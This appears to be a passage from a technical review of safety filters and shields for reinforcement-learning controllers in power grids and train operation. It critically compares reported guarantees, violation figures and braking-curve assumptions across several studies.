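The same approach can't enforce the voltage limits, because each voltage depends on all three devices as well as the loads and the solar output. Hussain and colleagues instead use a learned classifier to score the three policies' joint proposal, with a positive score meaning safe. If the score isn't positive, a second set of policies, trained mainly to raise that score, supplies the action.

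The classifier learns from simulated power flows labelled $y = +1$ if every voltage stayed within 0.97 to 1.03 times nominal and $y = -1$ if not. Its loss for a score $f$ is $\max(0,\, 1 - yf)$. An unsafe action with a score of zero or more has a loss of at least 1, which leads to a bound:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation in a step}) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, 1 - yf)\big].$$

The bound assumes that every executed action has a non-negative score, but the controller runs the replacement action without checking its score. The bound also depends on the average loss over future operation, which a validation loss only estimates. Even with a loss of 0.01, the bound would allow violations in nearly five of a day's 480 steps. A second bound covers violations from actions that the classifier had scored as very safe. Hussain and colleagues state it as a share of all violations, but their proof supports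 it only as a share of all steps.

#### What remained

They trained on 56 days of data and tested on eight others spread over the year, or 3,840 steps. Voltages broke the limits in 0.05% of test instances, which is about two steps, by at most 0.004 of nominal. That would still be inside the usual 5% band. (They also report an average violation of 0.00235 per step, summed over the network. That is about three times what two such steps could produce, so the figures don't fit together.)

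In the table, DDPG and TD3 are ordinary actor-critic methods, and RCPO adds a Lagrange multiplier. The PID-Lagrangian method sets the multiplier from the current violation, its running total and its trend. The violation score is the total size of the violations multiplied by their average number per step.

| Controller | Average reward (maximum 1) | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.929 | 35.010 |
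| RCPO | 0.933 | 5.103 |
| TD3 | 0.935 | 4.571 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 0.933 | 0.076 |
| Hussain and colleagues | 0.957 | 0.006 |
| Optimiser with a full network model | 0.989 | not reported |

The score multiplies the total size of violations by their frequency, so it exaggerates differences. A 13-fold advantage over PID-Lagrangian could mean that violations were 3.6 times smaller in total and 3.6 times rarer. Similarly, the cumulative score during training was 91% below that of the best Lagrangian method, but a 70% reduction in both size and frequency would be enough to produce that gap. Violations still occurred during training, though less often.

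All the learned controllers in the table used the device formulas, because the baselines could not learn the task without them. The differences therefore come from how the controllers handled the network. Hussain and colleagues credit the classifier and replacement policies, but their method also learned from the optimiser's solutions, and the baselines did not. Testing the method without those solutions would show how much they contributed.

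A decision takes 11 milliseconds with the classifier and 6 without it. Without the classifier, each device can run its own policy, but nothing checks the voltages before the devices act. The extra 5 milliseconds hardly matter when decisions are three minutes apart, so the main reason to drop the classifier would be a lack of communication between the devices. The optimiser took 11 to 25 minutes to plan a day, or 1.4 to 3.1 seconds per step, and sometimes failed to find a solution.

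### Faster projections that are only approximate

Exact projection is slow when the allowed set has a complicated shape. Chzhen and Donti (2026), in *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections*, train a network to approximate the projection. An encoder maps the proposed action to a point in an abstract space, a simple formula moves that point into a ball, and a decoder turns the result back into an action.

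The encoder and decoder first learn to reproduce allowed actions. They then train alongside a second network that classifies actions as allowed or not, so that points inside the ball decode to allowed actions as often as possible. The allowed set can have holes or separate pieces, so an ordinary convex projection cannot be used.

In optimisation tests, the method produced allowed points close to 100% of the time, in a fraction of a millisecond. In reinforcement learning tests, its actions were safer than those of PPO and of constrained methods. Chzhen and Donti say that it gives up provable guarantees and should not replace exact projection where limits are strict. Their optimisation problems had at most ten dimensions, far fewer than the 108 action values in PowerZooJax's generator task. Even a success rate close to 100% can be too low for a grid, since a filter that succeeds 99.9% of the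 time and acts every three minutes would fail about once every two days.

Engineers can also combine the two approaches. *Refining Graphical Neural Network Predictions Using Flow Matching for Optimal Power Flow* (2025), which schedules generators without reinforcement learning, uses a soft projection during training so that gradients can pass through it, and an exact iterative projection afterwards. The final schedule therefore meets the limits included in the projection, but it can be more expensive because the neural network was trained with a slightly different projection from the one it runs with.

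*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, cites a maximum voltage violation of 0.0104 of nominal remaining after projection. The figure comes from a power-grid study, *Physics-informed graph neural network surrogates for real-time transmission–distribution co-optimization* (Nawaz, Mustafa and colleagues, May 2026). That study trained a neural network to approximate the solutions of a power-flow optimiser, so the figure does not measure a reinforcement learning policy.

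The reported voltage violation is also hard to interpret second-hand. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe it as within the 5% operating band, but a voltage 0.0104 beyond a 5% limit would be outside the band. They make clear that the projection layer guarantees the limits only with a conventional solver as a fallback. The network produces a solution in 0.05 to 0.38 milliseconds, more than 4,000 times faster than a conventional solver, so using the fallback only occasionally would preserve most of the time savings.

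### When the guarantee fails

SAVER's projection, like any that stops at the edge of the predicted limit, leaves no margin for model errors. In the line example, aiming for 99% of the limit would keep the line within its limit despite a 10% error in the generators' assumed effects, but would leave some line capacity unused when the model is right.

The allowed set can also be empty, as when SAVER's inverters are too small for the day's solar output. The software then needs a fallback rule. Many filters allow violations of the limit but penalize them heavily, and return the least bad action, so a hard limit becomes soft when it matters most. The alternative is to give the filter stronger actions for these cases, such as cutting solar output.

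When the feasible set is empty, the cause is often an action the filter approved earlier, such as selling the battery's evening reserve. A barrier function that keeps 4 MWh in the battery prevents an empty set only if 4 MWh is enough, and the operator needs 5 MWh if the peak lasts half an hour longer than forecast.

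## Simulation checks before switching transmission lines

A safety filter can reduce an unsafe request to raise a generator's output, for example from 30 MW to 18 MW, but it can't scale down a switching request because a transmission line is either connected or disconnected. Shields for switching therefore usually simulate the proposed switch and block it if the result looks unsafe. In a 2026 test, a shield that simulated one step ahead kept the grid running longer after an outage but did not keep its lines within their limits.

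### Why the projection formula fails

A substation with two busbars and ten connections has $2^{10}$ possible layouts, half of them mirror images of the other half. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, count 405 switching actions on the 14-bus grid, or 203 without the mirror images. A program could treat each switch as a number between 0 and 1, project these numbers onto the set of values that satisfy the grid's limits, and round the result, but the rounded layout may break those limits.

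The linear model behind the projection formula fails too. Suppose three identical parallel lines carry 180 MW between them, and each has a limit of 100 MW. When line $e$ opens, the flow on another line $\ell$ becomes

$$f_\ell^{(e)} = f_\ell + L_{\ell,e}\, f_e,$$

where $L_{\ell,e}$ is the share of the lost flow that moves to line $\ell$. Here the share is one half, so opening one line raises each of the others from 60 to 90 MW. Adding the effects of two openings would predict 120 MW on the last line, but it actually carries all 180 MW. The shares change as soon as the first line opens, so no fixed set of coefficients describes every combination of switches. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, use this formula only to shortlist line openings, and then run a full simulation of each one.

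### A shield that looks one step ahead

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, put a simulation check between a PPO policy and Grid2Op, the simulator that RL2Grid also uses. The policy can do nothing or open one line. The shield simulates the proposed action $\tilde a_t$ for one step and predicts the loading $\hat\rho_\ell$ of every line. The controller then executes

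$$a_t = \begin{cases} \tilde a_t & \text{if } \max_\ell \hat\rho_\ell \le 0.98, \\ \text{do nothing} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is the version in Malik's appendix. The main text sets the limit at 1 and describes a search for the safe action that differs least from the proposal. The two versions would often give the same action, because doing nothing is one change away from opening a line, while opening a different line is two. They differ when doing nothing is unsafe, as it often is after an outage.

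Malik trained the policies on the 14-bus grid and tested them in episodes of at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. For the outage test, Malik forced a line out of service and averaged the results over 20 episodes. The hierarchical controller adds a high-level policy that chooses from a preset list of network layouts. Peak loading in the table is the highest loading of any line during an episode, averaged over episodes.

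| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus, no outage | PPO | 164 | 0.92 | not reported |
| 14-bus, no outage | PPO with shield | 188 | 0.89 | not reported |
| 14-bus, no outage | Random actions with shield | 102 | 0.96 | not reported |
| 14-bus, forced outage | PPO | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 14-bus, forced outage | PPO with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
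| 14-bus, forced outage | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | PPO | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical without shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After an outage, the shield roughly tripled the time that PPO kept the grid running. Malik makes the stronger claim that the shield enforces safety as an invariant, a property that stays true once it is true, regardless of how good the policy is. But with the shield active, mean peak loading was 1.14, so lines exceeded their limits, and episodes averaged 158 steps, so some ended early.

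Some of those overloads may not be failures of the shield. Losing a line can overload others before the controller can act, and no filter on actions can prevent that. But a limit that holds only until the first outage is of little use to a grid operator as an invariant.

Policy quality also matters more than Malik claims. With random proposals and no outage, the shielded controller lasted only 102 steps. Mean peak loading was 0.96, so something other than overloads may have ended many of these episodes. A controller that can open lines but not close them could gradually split the grid into disconnected parts.

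The hierarchical controller survived all 20 outage episodes, but this is weak evidence that the shield helped, because it blocked only five actions across those episodes. Malik does not report an outage test of the hierarchical policy without the shield, so the policy alone may explain the result. Twenty survivals are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%, by the formula for clean trials.

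On the large grid, every controller survived all 200 steps, including PPO without a shield. PPO's peak loading was 0.88, almost the same as the full design's 0.87, and adding the shield without the hierarchy gave a slightly worse 0.91. The test was probably too easy to show differences between the controllers. Malik also doesn't include a do-nothing controller, which lasted 847 steps on average in Zetto and colleagues' test on the 14-bus grid.

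For the large-grid test, Malik also describes a grid with 118 buses and 59 lines, but the standard 118-bus grid has 186 lines. The policies had trained only on the 14-bus grid, which has 20 lines, and Malik doesn't explain how a neural network with one output per line could run on a grid with more lines.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

In the outage test, the shield blocked about one action every seven steps and did nothing instead, without checking whether doing nothing was safe. As in RL2Grid, a line trips if it stays overloaded, and the default rules in Grid2Op's *Parameters* then keep it disconnected for ten steps. Under those rules, a line also trips immediately if its flow passes a higher threshold, such as twice the limit. If the shield does nothing and an overload persists, the grid therefore loses another line.

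The fixed threshold can also block a partial recovery. Suppose an outage pushes a line to 130% of its limit, and one switch would reduce this to 105%. The shield rejects the switch because 105% is above the 98% threshold, and leaves the line at 130%. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) uses a better rule, which blocks an action only if the predicted peak loading is above both the limit and the present peak.

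The test used the 14-bus grid, where a simulated opponent disconnected a random line for four hours, twice a day. A neural network chose the actions after being trained to imitate two search programs. The first, a greedy search, simulates every action one step ahead and picks the one with the lowest peak loading. The second, an outage-aware search, also simulates the loss of further lines, but the greedy search takes over while a line is already out.

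| Controller | Days completed | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 46.6% | – |
| Greedy search | 81.8% | 680 ms |
| Outage-aware search | 92.4% | 4,700 ms |
| Neural network alone | 86.3% | 0.6 ms |
| Network with check, otherwise do nothing | 89.6% | 11 ms |
| Network with check, greedy search during overloads | 93.8% | 33 ms |
| Network with check, outage-aware search during overloads | 95.2% | 93 ms |

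The check prevented about a quarter of the network's failures. Switching to a greedy search whenever a line was overloaded prevented 40% of the remaining failures, so the choice of fallback mattered at least as much as the check. The combined controllers were much faster than either search alone because they ran the search only during overloads.

In *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, Liu and Tian (2026) ran 90 short episodes on the 14-bus grid, each starting with the loss of one or two lines. The grid collapsed in 53.3% of episodes when the controller did nothing, 11.1% when it simulated each candidate action five steps ahead, and 12.2% when it used a neural network to predict those five steps. In five of the 90 episodes, the grid collapsed during the initial outage, before any controller could act.

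In one of their cases, the most loaded line was at 180% of its limit. Doing nothing led to a cascade, and so did all six available changes to generation. Reconnecting a line reduced the highest line loading to 87%. Malik's controller could not have done this, because it has no action that reconnects a line.

A fixed threshold can also block a safe action. In the same case, the neural network predicted a peak of 173% for the reconnection, about twice the true value. A shield with a limit of 98% would have blocked the reconnection, which was the only safe action. Liu and Tian's controller chose it because it ranked best among the eight candidates.

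### Looking further ahead

A one-step simulation does not show whether an overload will clear or trip a line two steps later. Krame Kadurha and colleagues had this problem when preparing a 118-bus grid for planned outages. When they ranked layouts by their predicted loading just after the outage, some highly ranked layouts failed later. They got better results using a record of layouts that had lasted through the whole outage in earlier simulations.

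Their controller normally simulates two steps. If a line is already overloaded and the chosen action leads to a collapse within eight steps (40 minutes), a safeguard looks for an alternative. It replaces the action only if the alternative keeps the grid running longer than both the original action and doing nothing would. The controller completed 706 of 764 week-long scenarios with this safeguard and 688 without it, compared with 152 for doing nothing.

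The controller completed 34 scenarios only with the safeguard and 16 only without it. The safeguard can hurt because surviving longer in an eight-step simulation doesn't guarantee surviving the week. The overall completion rate is also partly due to a quirk of the benchmark. The simulated attacker stops targeting a region if one of its target lines is already disconnected, so the controller keeps such lines disconnected to prevent attacks. This reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. On a real grid, disconnecting lines this way would sacrifice spare capacity.

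Simulating switches ahead of time can also help during training. Zetto and colleagues trained a controller for the 14-bus grid with a tree search, which simulates sequences of switches and favours those that keep the grid running longest. The controller survived 98.4% of each four-week episode on average, compared with 91.8% for the best PPO variant, but it needed about 40 million training steps, while the PPO variant needed about 100,000.

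### Surviving the next outage

A switch can leave every line within its limit and still make the grid fragile. With all three parallel lines in service, losing one puts the other two at 90% of their limits. If a controller has already opened one to relieve congestion elsewhere, the remaining two run at 90%, which passes Malik's check, but losing either would put the last line at 180%.

Grid operators guard against this with N-1 security, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single component. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) describes it as an established principle among transmission operators. To apply it to switching, de Jong and colleagues score each action $a$ by the worst peak loading over a set of possible line losses:

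$$\rho^{N-1}(a) = \max_{\ell}\; \rho^{\max}(a, \ell),$$

where $\rho^{\max}(a,\ell)$ is the peak loading after action $a$ and the loss of line $\ell$. Their outage-aware search picks the action with the lowest score among those that cause no overload while all lines are in service. If every action leads to a collapse after some line loss, it goes back to the greedy search.

The benefit was much smaller in a test on the 118-bus grid. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) applied an N-1 check to the ten actions that a neural network ranked highest. The average score rose from 43.8 to 44.4, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and completing every episode scores 80. This gain is well within the variation between random seeds. De Jong and colleagues' search considered every action, so it was more likely to find a secure one.

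Neither check provides full N-1 security. De Jong and colleagues leave out lines whose loss makes the 14-bus grid almost impossible to run, and Hassouna and colleagues leave out one whose loss always starts a cascade. Both checks cover only line failures, although generators can fail too. The checks also don't run while the grid appears to be operating normally. De Jong and colleagues' controller acts only when some line reaches 97% of its limit, so it would do nothing about the two parallel lines at 90%.

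A full check of ten candidate actions against 185 possible line losses would take 1,850 simulations for a single step, and eight times as many for eight steps of lookahead. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) proposes avoiding some of these simulations with a neural network that predicts the peak loading one step ahead. Such a network can rank candidates quickly, but as the 173% prediction shows, a learned estimate can be too inaccurate for deciding whether an action is safe.

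The fallback should be checked as carefully as the original action. When no ordinary action looks good enough, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller tries changing generation and storage, then cutting nearby renewable output, then cutting all renewable output. It uses the first option that keeps the grid running through the simulated horizon. A stricter shield would look for this fallback before approving a switch, and reject the switch if any single outage would leave no workable response. That would bring the check closer to persistent feasibility, at least for the outages on its list. Krame Kadurha and colleagues simulated planned outages but not unannounced ones.

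### Wrong forecasts and wrong measurements

Malik's shield predicts the next step with the same simulator that runs the episode. The tests therefore leave out most of the errors a shield would face on a real grid, such as outdated line ratings. With a threshold of 0.98, a line predicted to be just under the threshold would overload if its true loading were more than about 2% higher than predicted.

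*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) tests switching plans under conditions that differ from those they were made for. The researchers planned switching actions for one set of scenarios, then changed the wind output or the balance between the grid's western and eastern halves. The plans then performed badly in many more scenarios, often by a larger margin. Simulating each switch under several plausible forecasts would catch some of these failures, but would require even more computation.

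A simulation can also start from the wrong state. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes a way to test this in Grid2Op by corrupting the measurements a controller receives while leaving the grid unchanged. Some readings drop to zero and others are wrong by a random factor, for half an hour on average. The paper also simulates deliberate attacks that change readings by up to 10%, and earlier work found that an operator's error checks can miss changes of that size. If such an attack made the shield underestimate a line's loading by 10%, the shield would approve a switch with a predicted loading of 97% when the line would actually run at about 108%.

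## Keeping one train within its speed limits

A safety filter for a train has much less to predict than one for a power grid. The state is little more than a position and a speed, the controller adjusts a single force, and a short formula gives the braking distance. Railways with automatic driving also have a separate system that brakes the train if it goes too fast, which changes how much a guarantee about the learned controller matters.

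### The driving task

Between two stations, the controller has to arrive on time, use little energy, give a smooth ride and stay below every speed limit. The train moves according to

$$M\frac{dv}{dt} = u - M\,r(v) - M\,g\,i(x),$$

where $M$ is the mass, $v$ the speed, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $i(x)$ the gradient at position $x$, positive uphill. The force $u$ is positive when the motors pull and negative when the brakes act. $r(v)$ is the running resistance per kilogram, which engineers usually model with the Davis equation, a quadratic in the speed.

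*Virtual Coupling Train Following Control Using High Order Control Barrier Functions* (Li, Tong and Giua, 2025) gives figures for a 383-tonne train. When the train coasts at 20 metres per second on level track, resistance slows it by only 0.034 metres per second each second. On a 1% downhill gradient, gravity speeds it up by 0.098 metres per second each second, so the train would gain speed with its motors off.

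Trains roll easily, so coasting saves energy and adds little time. Suppose this train is doing 20 m/s on level track, 1,340 metres before its stop, and its brakes slow it at 1 m/s². It can hold its speed and brake over the last 200 metres, or cut the motors now, coast down to 18 m/s and brake over the last 162 metres. Coasting takes about three seconds longer and saves about 4 kWh. On the Guangzhou metro, traction accounted for more than half of all operating energy in 2022, so small savings on each run add up.

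Optimal control theory shows that the run that uses the least energy for a given timetable consists of full traction, constant speed, coasting and full braking. Working out when to switch between them is harder if gradients and speed limits keep changing, so researchers have tried reinforcement learning.

### Braking distance

A train that brakes at rate $b$ from speed $v$ to speed $w$ covers a distance of

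$$d = \frac{v^2 - w^2}{2b}.$$

A train travelling at 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 1 m/s², needs 150 metres to slow to 10 m/s. If a 10 m/s limit starts 120 metres ahead, the train's state is not persistently feasible. The train would pass a check of its current speed, but even with full braking it will enter the slower section at 12.6 m/s.

The remedy is to compare the speed with a braking curve, $\sqrt{w^2 + 2bd}$, the highest speed from which the train can still slow to $w$ in the remaining distance $d$. At 120 metres the curve allows 18.4 m/s, so the train was already going too fast.

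The curve depends on the assumed braking rate, and real conditions can be worse. The table shows what happens if the controller commands full braking exactly 150 metres before the lower limit.

| Conditions | Distance needed | Speed at the 10 m/s limit |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 150 m | 10.0 m/s |
| Brakes take 1.5 s to act | 180 m | 12.6 m/s |
| A 2% downhill gradient missing from the track data | 187 m | 12.6 m/s |
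| Wet rail, braking at 0.7 m/s² | 214 m | 13.8 m/s |
| All three | 328 m | 16.7 m/s |

Together the errors add 178 metres to the braking distance, more than the 131 metres their separate effects add up to, because the gradient offsets a larger share of a weaker brake's force. The second row assumes that the train holds its speed during the delay. If the motors are still accelerating it at 1 m/s², it needs 212 metres instead of 180.

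### A separate system for braking

*Data Integrity Threats and Countermeasures in Railway Spot Transmission Systems* (2017) describes how, in metros, automatic train protection (ATP) determines the safe speed profile and a separate system, automatic train operation (ATO), drives the train under ATP's supervision. A learned controller would replace ATO.

The European Train Control System (ETCS) includes this kind of protection. According to *Braking curves*, from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), ETCS monitors the train's position and speed, predicts how it would slow down, and commands the brakes if it might otherwise exceed a limit. Automatic train operation (ATO) controls traction and ordinary braking, but ERA's *ETCS control elements (CNT)* specifies that ATO does not command the emergency brake.

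ETCS predicts an emergency-braking curve and sets several limits below it, as ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2022) explains. A driver who goes slightly too fast gets a warning and some time to react before ETCS intervenes. A calculator from ERA (2024) accounts for the gradient profile, areas of reduced adhesion and areas where the train is not allowed to use some of its brakes, so ATP already covers much of what is left to chance in the table above.

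That caution can make ETCS intervene unnecessarily. *ETCS Braking curves*, from the Czech signalling company AŽD, shows this can happen even when a train is braking gently and would stop about 30 metres short of its target. A later AŽD presentation, also titled *ETCS Braking curves* (2024), traces the problem to two assumptions. The calculation treats the train's speed as constant or rising, and it allows the full time for the brakes to build up, although the train is already slowing with its brakes on. Engineers at an ERA (2024) workshop were still asking how to improve the handling of poor adhesion and how to avoid assuming the worst gradient anywhere under the train.

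### S-PPO: choosing again

S-PPO, a design from 2024, adds a safety check to PPO. The policy gives a probability to each of the four driving regimes and draws one. Before the simulated train moves, the program predicts its speed over the next stretch of track, at most 30 metres long. If the speed would exceed the limit at any point, the program removes that regime, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and draws again.

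Suppose the policy gives full traction a probability of 0.5, constant speed and coasting 0.2 each, and braking 0.1. If full traction fails the check, the other probabilities are rescaled to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. This keeps the relative probabilities of the safe actions the same, whereas a shield with a fixed replacement would discard them. The learning update must use the rescaled probabilities, because using 0.2 for an action drawn with probability 0.4 will bias the gradient estimate.

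Checking 30 metres ahead is enough for a train that needs 150 metres to slow down because S-PPO uses the limit curve from ATP, which already falls ahead of a slower section. Close to that curve, only braking passes the check. The guarantee therefore holds only if the curve is right and the simulated brakes can slow the train fast enough to follow it.

#### The Yizhuang line test

The researchers trained S-PPO on a simulated run of 1,975 metres between two stations on Beijing's Yizhuang line, with a planned time of 130 seconds. They compared it with ordinary PPO, which received a penalty of −1 for each unsafe action. Under ordinary PPO, the simulated train stays where it is after an unsafe choice and the policy tries again, which isn't possible with a real train.

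Each method ran with three reward functions, and all six runs finished within 0.6 seconds of the planned time. S-PPO used 21.1 to 22.1 kWh and penalised PPO used 22.3 to 22.6 kWh, so S-PPO saved 2.4% to 5.3%, depending on the reward. The best reward gives the maximum punctuality score for any arrival up to the planned time. The energy part of the reward still discourages early arrival, because running faster than necessary wastes energy.

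S-PPO also proposed fewer unsafe actions. About 4% of its 5,000 training episodes had more than ten, compared with 43% for penalised PPO. Part of that gap comes from the counting method. If a policy chooses an unsafe action half the time in some state, penalised PPO averages one unsafe choice there before it moves on, because it can repeat the mistake. S-PPO averages 0.5, because it removes the action after the first attempt.

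The check did not always make learning steadier. When the reward came only at the end of the run, S-PPO learned more slowly and less steadily than penalised PPO, although it found a better run. S-PPO also still proposed some unsafe actions late in training, so the check would have to stay on in operation.

The simulation, like those in most such studies, treats the train as a single point. A real train must obey a low limit until its last car has left the slow section, so the limit curve must allow for the train's length.

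### Building a shield from a rule

S-PPO relies on a braking curve that someone else has worked out. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how a program can compute an equivalent of that curve from a written rule and a rough model of the system. They write the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, in which $G(\text{speed} < \text{limit})$ means that the speed is always below the limit.

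The program turns the rule and the model into a game between the controller, which picks actions, and an opponent, which picks any outcome the model allows. It marks every rule-breaking state as lost, then marks every state from which the opponent can force the game into a lost state, and repeats the second step until no new states are marked. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if every possible outcome stays inside that region.

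A train approaching the 10 m/s limit shows how this makes the shield brake in advance. Suppose each step lasts one second and braking removes 1 m/s. At 11 m/s, the train needs 10.5 metres to slow to the limit, so any state at that speed with less distance left is lost. At 12 m/s, it travels 11.5 metres while slowing to 11 m/s, so it needs 22 metres in total. Repeating this up to 20 m/s gives 150 metres, which matches the formula. If the model allows any braking rate between 0.7 and 1 m/s², the opponent will always pick 0.7, and the shield will start braking from 20 m/s 214 metres before the limit.

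Their example is a 100-litre water tank with a valve that has to stay open for at least three seconds. Up to two litres a second can flow in while none flows out, so the shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The rule only forbids overflow, and the program calculates the 93-litre limit.

#### What the model has to include

The real system may be continuous and partly unknown, but the model must have finitely many states and include everything the real system can do. If the train does something the model rules out, the guarantee no longer applies. In their construction, Alshiekh and colleagues count such an event as a win for the controller, since no controller can plan for behaviour that its model excludes.

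Including every possible failure isn't practical either. If the opponent may switch the brakes off completely, a train approaching the limit too fast on level track effectively has no way to slow down in time, however far away the limit is. Somebody therefore has to decide which failures to leave out, and the proof does not show whether that decision was sensible.

A compromise is to block only actions whose risk of a violation is above a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit that does this by calculating the risk of every action in every state. A railway could use it to treat very slippery rail as unlikely instead of impossible. But a threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole journey. If a controller took an independent 0.1% risk at each of 500 decisions, the chance of at least one violation would be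 39%.

#### Why the shield usually has to stay on

A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can correct the policy's choice if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that with correction, as with projection, the policy may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, even with a penalty for proposing them. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

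### SSA-DRL: learning from the corrections

In *How to ensure a safe control strategy?*, Zhao (2023) lists eleven earlier train-control studies. Four of them penalize the controller for going too fast or failing to avoid danger, and two state the limit in their model without mentioning it in the learning algorithm. Zhao's own design, SSA-DRL, is meant to make the policy less dependent on its shield. It combines the shield with a search tree, an additional learner and an actor-critic method, either DDPG or SAC. *Autonomous Operations With a Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Urban Rail Transit* (Zhao, Xun and colleagues, 2025) is a journal version of this work.

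#### The rule and the search

Zhao illustrates the shield with a section of track with a single limit of 120 km/h. The rule keeps the speed between 1 and 119 km/h and is meant to stop the train from switching directly between traction and braking. If the minimum speed were applied literally, the train could not start or stop at a station, so a working version has to suspend the minimum there.

The 1 km/h margin is reasonable if the computer is fast and the motors shut off instantly. At the train's maximum acceleration of 1.2 m/s², its speed rises by 0.86 km/h during a typical 200-millisecond control cycle. If the motors take another half second to shut off, the speed rises by about 3 km/h in total and the train exceeds the limit.

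More seriously, the rule concerns only the present speed. The shield in the example takes as input whether the speed is below 1, between 1 and 119, or above 119 km/h, but not the train's position, so it can't account for a lower limit further along the line. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues could do so only if the model included the distance to that limit and the braking rate.

When the shield rejects an action, the search tree looks for a good replacement. It simulates each safe alternative, lets the policy propose what to do next, and discards branches that become unsafe. It then scores the surviving branches from the end backwards:

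$$R = r + 0.9 \times (\text{average } R \text{ of the next steps}),$$

where $r$ is the reward at that step. The shield uses the alternative with the highest score.

The search ends at the next update of the policy network, because the updated policy might act differently. With an update every five steps, it looks at most five steps ahead, and sometimes only one. The training schedule therefore determines how far ahead it looks, although safety depends on the braking distance. The search also begins only after the shield has rejected an action, so it can't catch an action that looks safe now but commits the train to a later violation.

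#### The additional learner

SSA-DRL stores the complete runs with the highest rewards. An additional policy network learns to copy the actions in these runs by minimising the squared difference between its own actions and the stored ones. The stored actions are the ones the train carried out, so where an unsafe proposal was corrected, the network learns the corrected action.

Zhao tested the design on simulated runs in both directions over eight sections of Chengdu's Line 17, sixteen cases in total. The table gives the average number of corrections per run across all sixteen. The plain-shield versions have no additional learner.

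| Controller | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with a plain shield | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SSA-DRL with SAC | 17.7 | 0.1 |
| DDPG with a plain shield | 50.7 | 60.5 |
| SSA-DRL with DDPG | 24.2 | 9.6 |

With a plain shield, the policies needed as many corrections after training as during it, just as Alshiekh and colleagues warned. SSA-DRL with SAC needed about one correction every eleven runs. The DDPG version improved much less, and on one section it still needed 27 corrections per run.

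#### What zero overspeeds means here

Neither version of SSA-DRL exceeded the speed limit in any of the sixteen cases. Zhao tested each version with 50 runs per case, from five training seeds. But the shield was active and checked actions against the same train model that the simulation used, so a correctly programmed shield should have prevented every overspeed. The number of corrections the shield made is therefore more informative than the number of overspeeds.

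In another test, Zhao fed the shield a constant command for full traction, and the shield had to correct it 102 times in a run of at most 146 steps. This again shows that a policy that has learned nothing can look safe as long as the shield corrects its commands.

A low correction count is not enough either, because a slow train rarely needs correcting. When Zhao ran a SAC controller on a section it had not been trained on, it needed no corrections but took 500 seconds for a trip scheduled to take 259. Even on the sections they had been trained on, the controllers were late on average in 30 of 32 cases, five of them by more than the 30 seconds Zhao allowed.

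Their low energy use is also hard to judge, because the simulated figures subtract energy recovered by braking, while the figures recorded on the real line do not. A slower train also uses less energy anyway.

Zhao also disturbed the actions at random, but reported how similar the speed profiles remained, not whether the train exceeded its limit. None of these tests varied the braking rate, the adhesion or the delay before the brakes act, and errors in these are the most likely to make the shield fail. Most decisions took less than 20 milliseconds, well within the control cycle, but a safety function has to meet its deadline every time.

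### What the guarantee adds to train protection

A more recent design includes the missing braking check. Sophia University's *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework* (2026) describes a controller by Mingyu Lyu and Masafumi Miyatake whose safety filter enforces both speed limits and braking feasibility. The policy is a form of SAC with a memory of earlier states, which helps it account for delays in traction and braking. In simulations of sections about two kilometres long, the controller learned faster than PPO, DDPG and ordinary SAC, and used close to the minimum energy found by dynamic programming.

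On a line with ATP, even a perfect filter of this kind may never be what prevents an accident. In the earlier example, a train must slow from 20 to 10 m/s. Suppose ATP allows for 1.5 seconds of brake delay and a wet-rail braking rate of 0.7 m/s², while the filter assumes instant brakes and 1 m/s². ATP will intervene 244 metres before the limit. The filter would not act until 150 metres before it, which is 94 metres after ATP intervenes.

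The filter is more useful if it keeps the train below the ATP curve with a margin, because it then prevents unnecessary interventions, which delay trains and jolt passengers. This guarantees smooth operation more than safety, and engineers should measure it by counting ATP interventions. Counting overspeeds against the posted limit misses these interventions, since ATP can brake a train that has not exceeded any limit. For the gently braking train in AŽD's analysis, the controller would have to follow the ETCS curve even though its own braking plan was safe.

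A filter can also provide some protection if ATP fails, but only if the filter doesn't fail for the same reason. If both use the same track data, a gradient missing from that data will cause errors in both. Neither can improve grip on wet rail, so safety there depends on braking early enough.

During training in a simulator, the filter is useful because it improves learning, and S-PPO's energy savings are modest evidence that it does. The filter would matter much more if the controller kept learning on a real train. ATP would protect passengers from unsafe actions the controller tried, but frequent emergency braking would make the service unusable.

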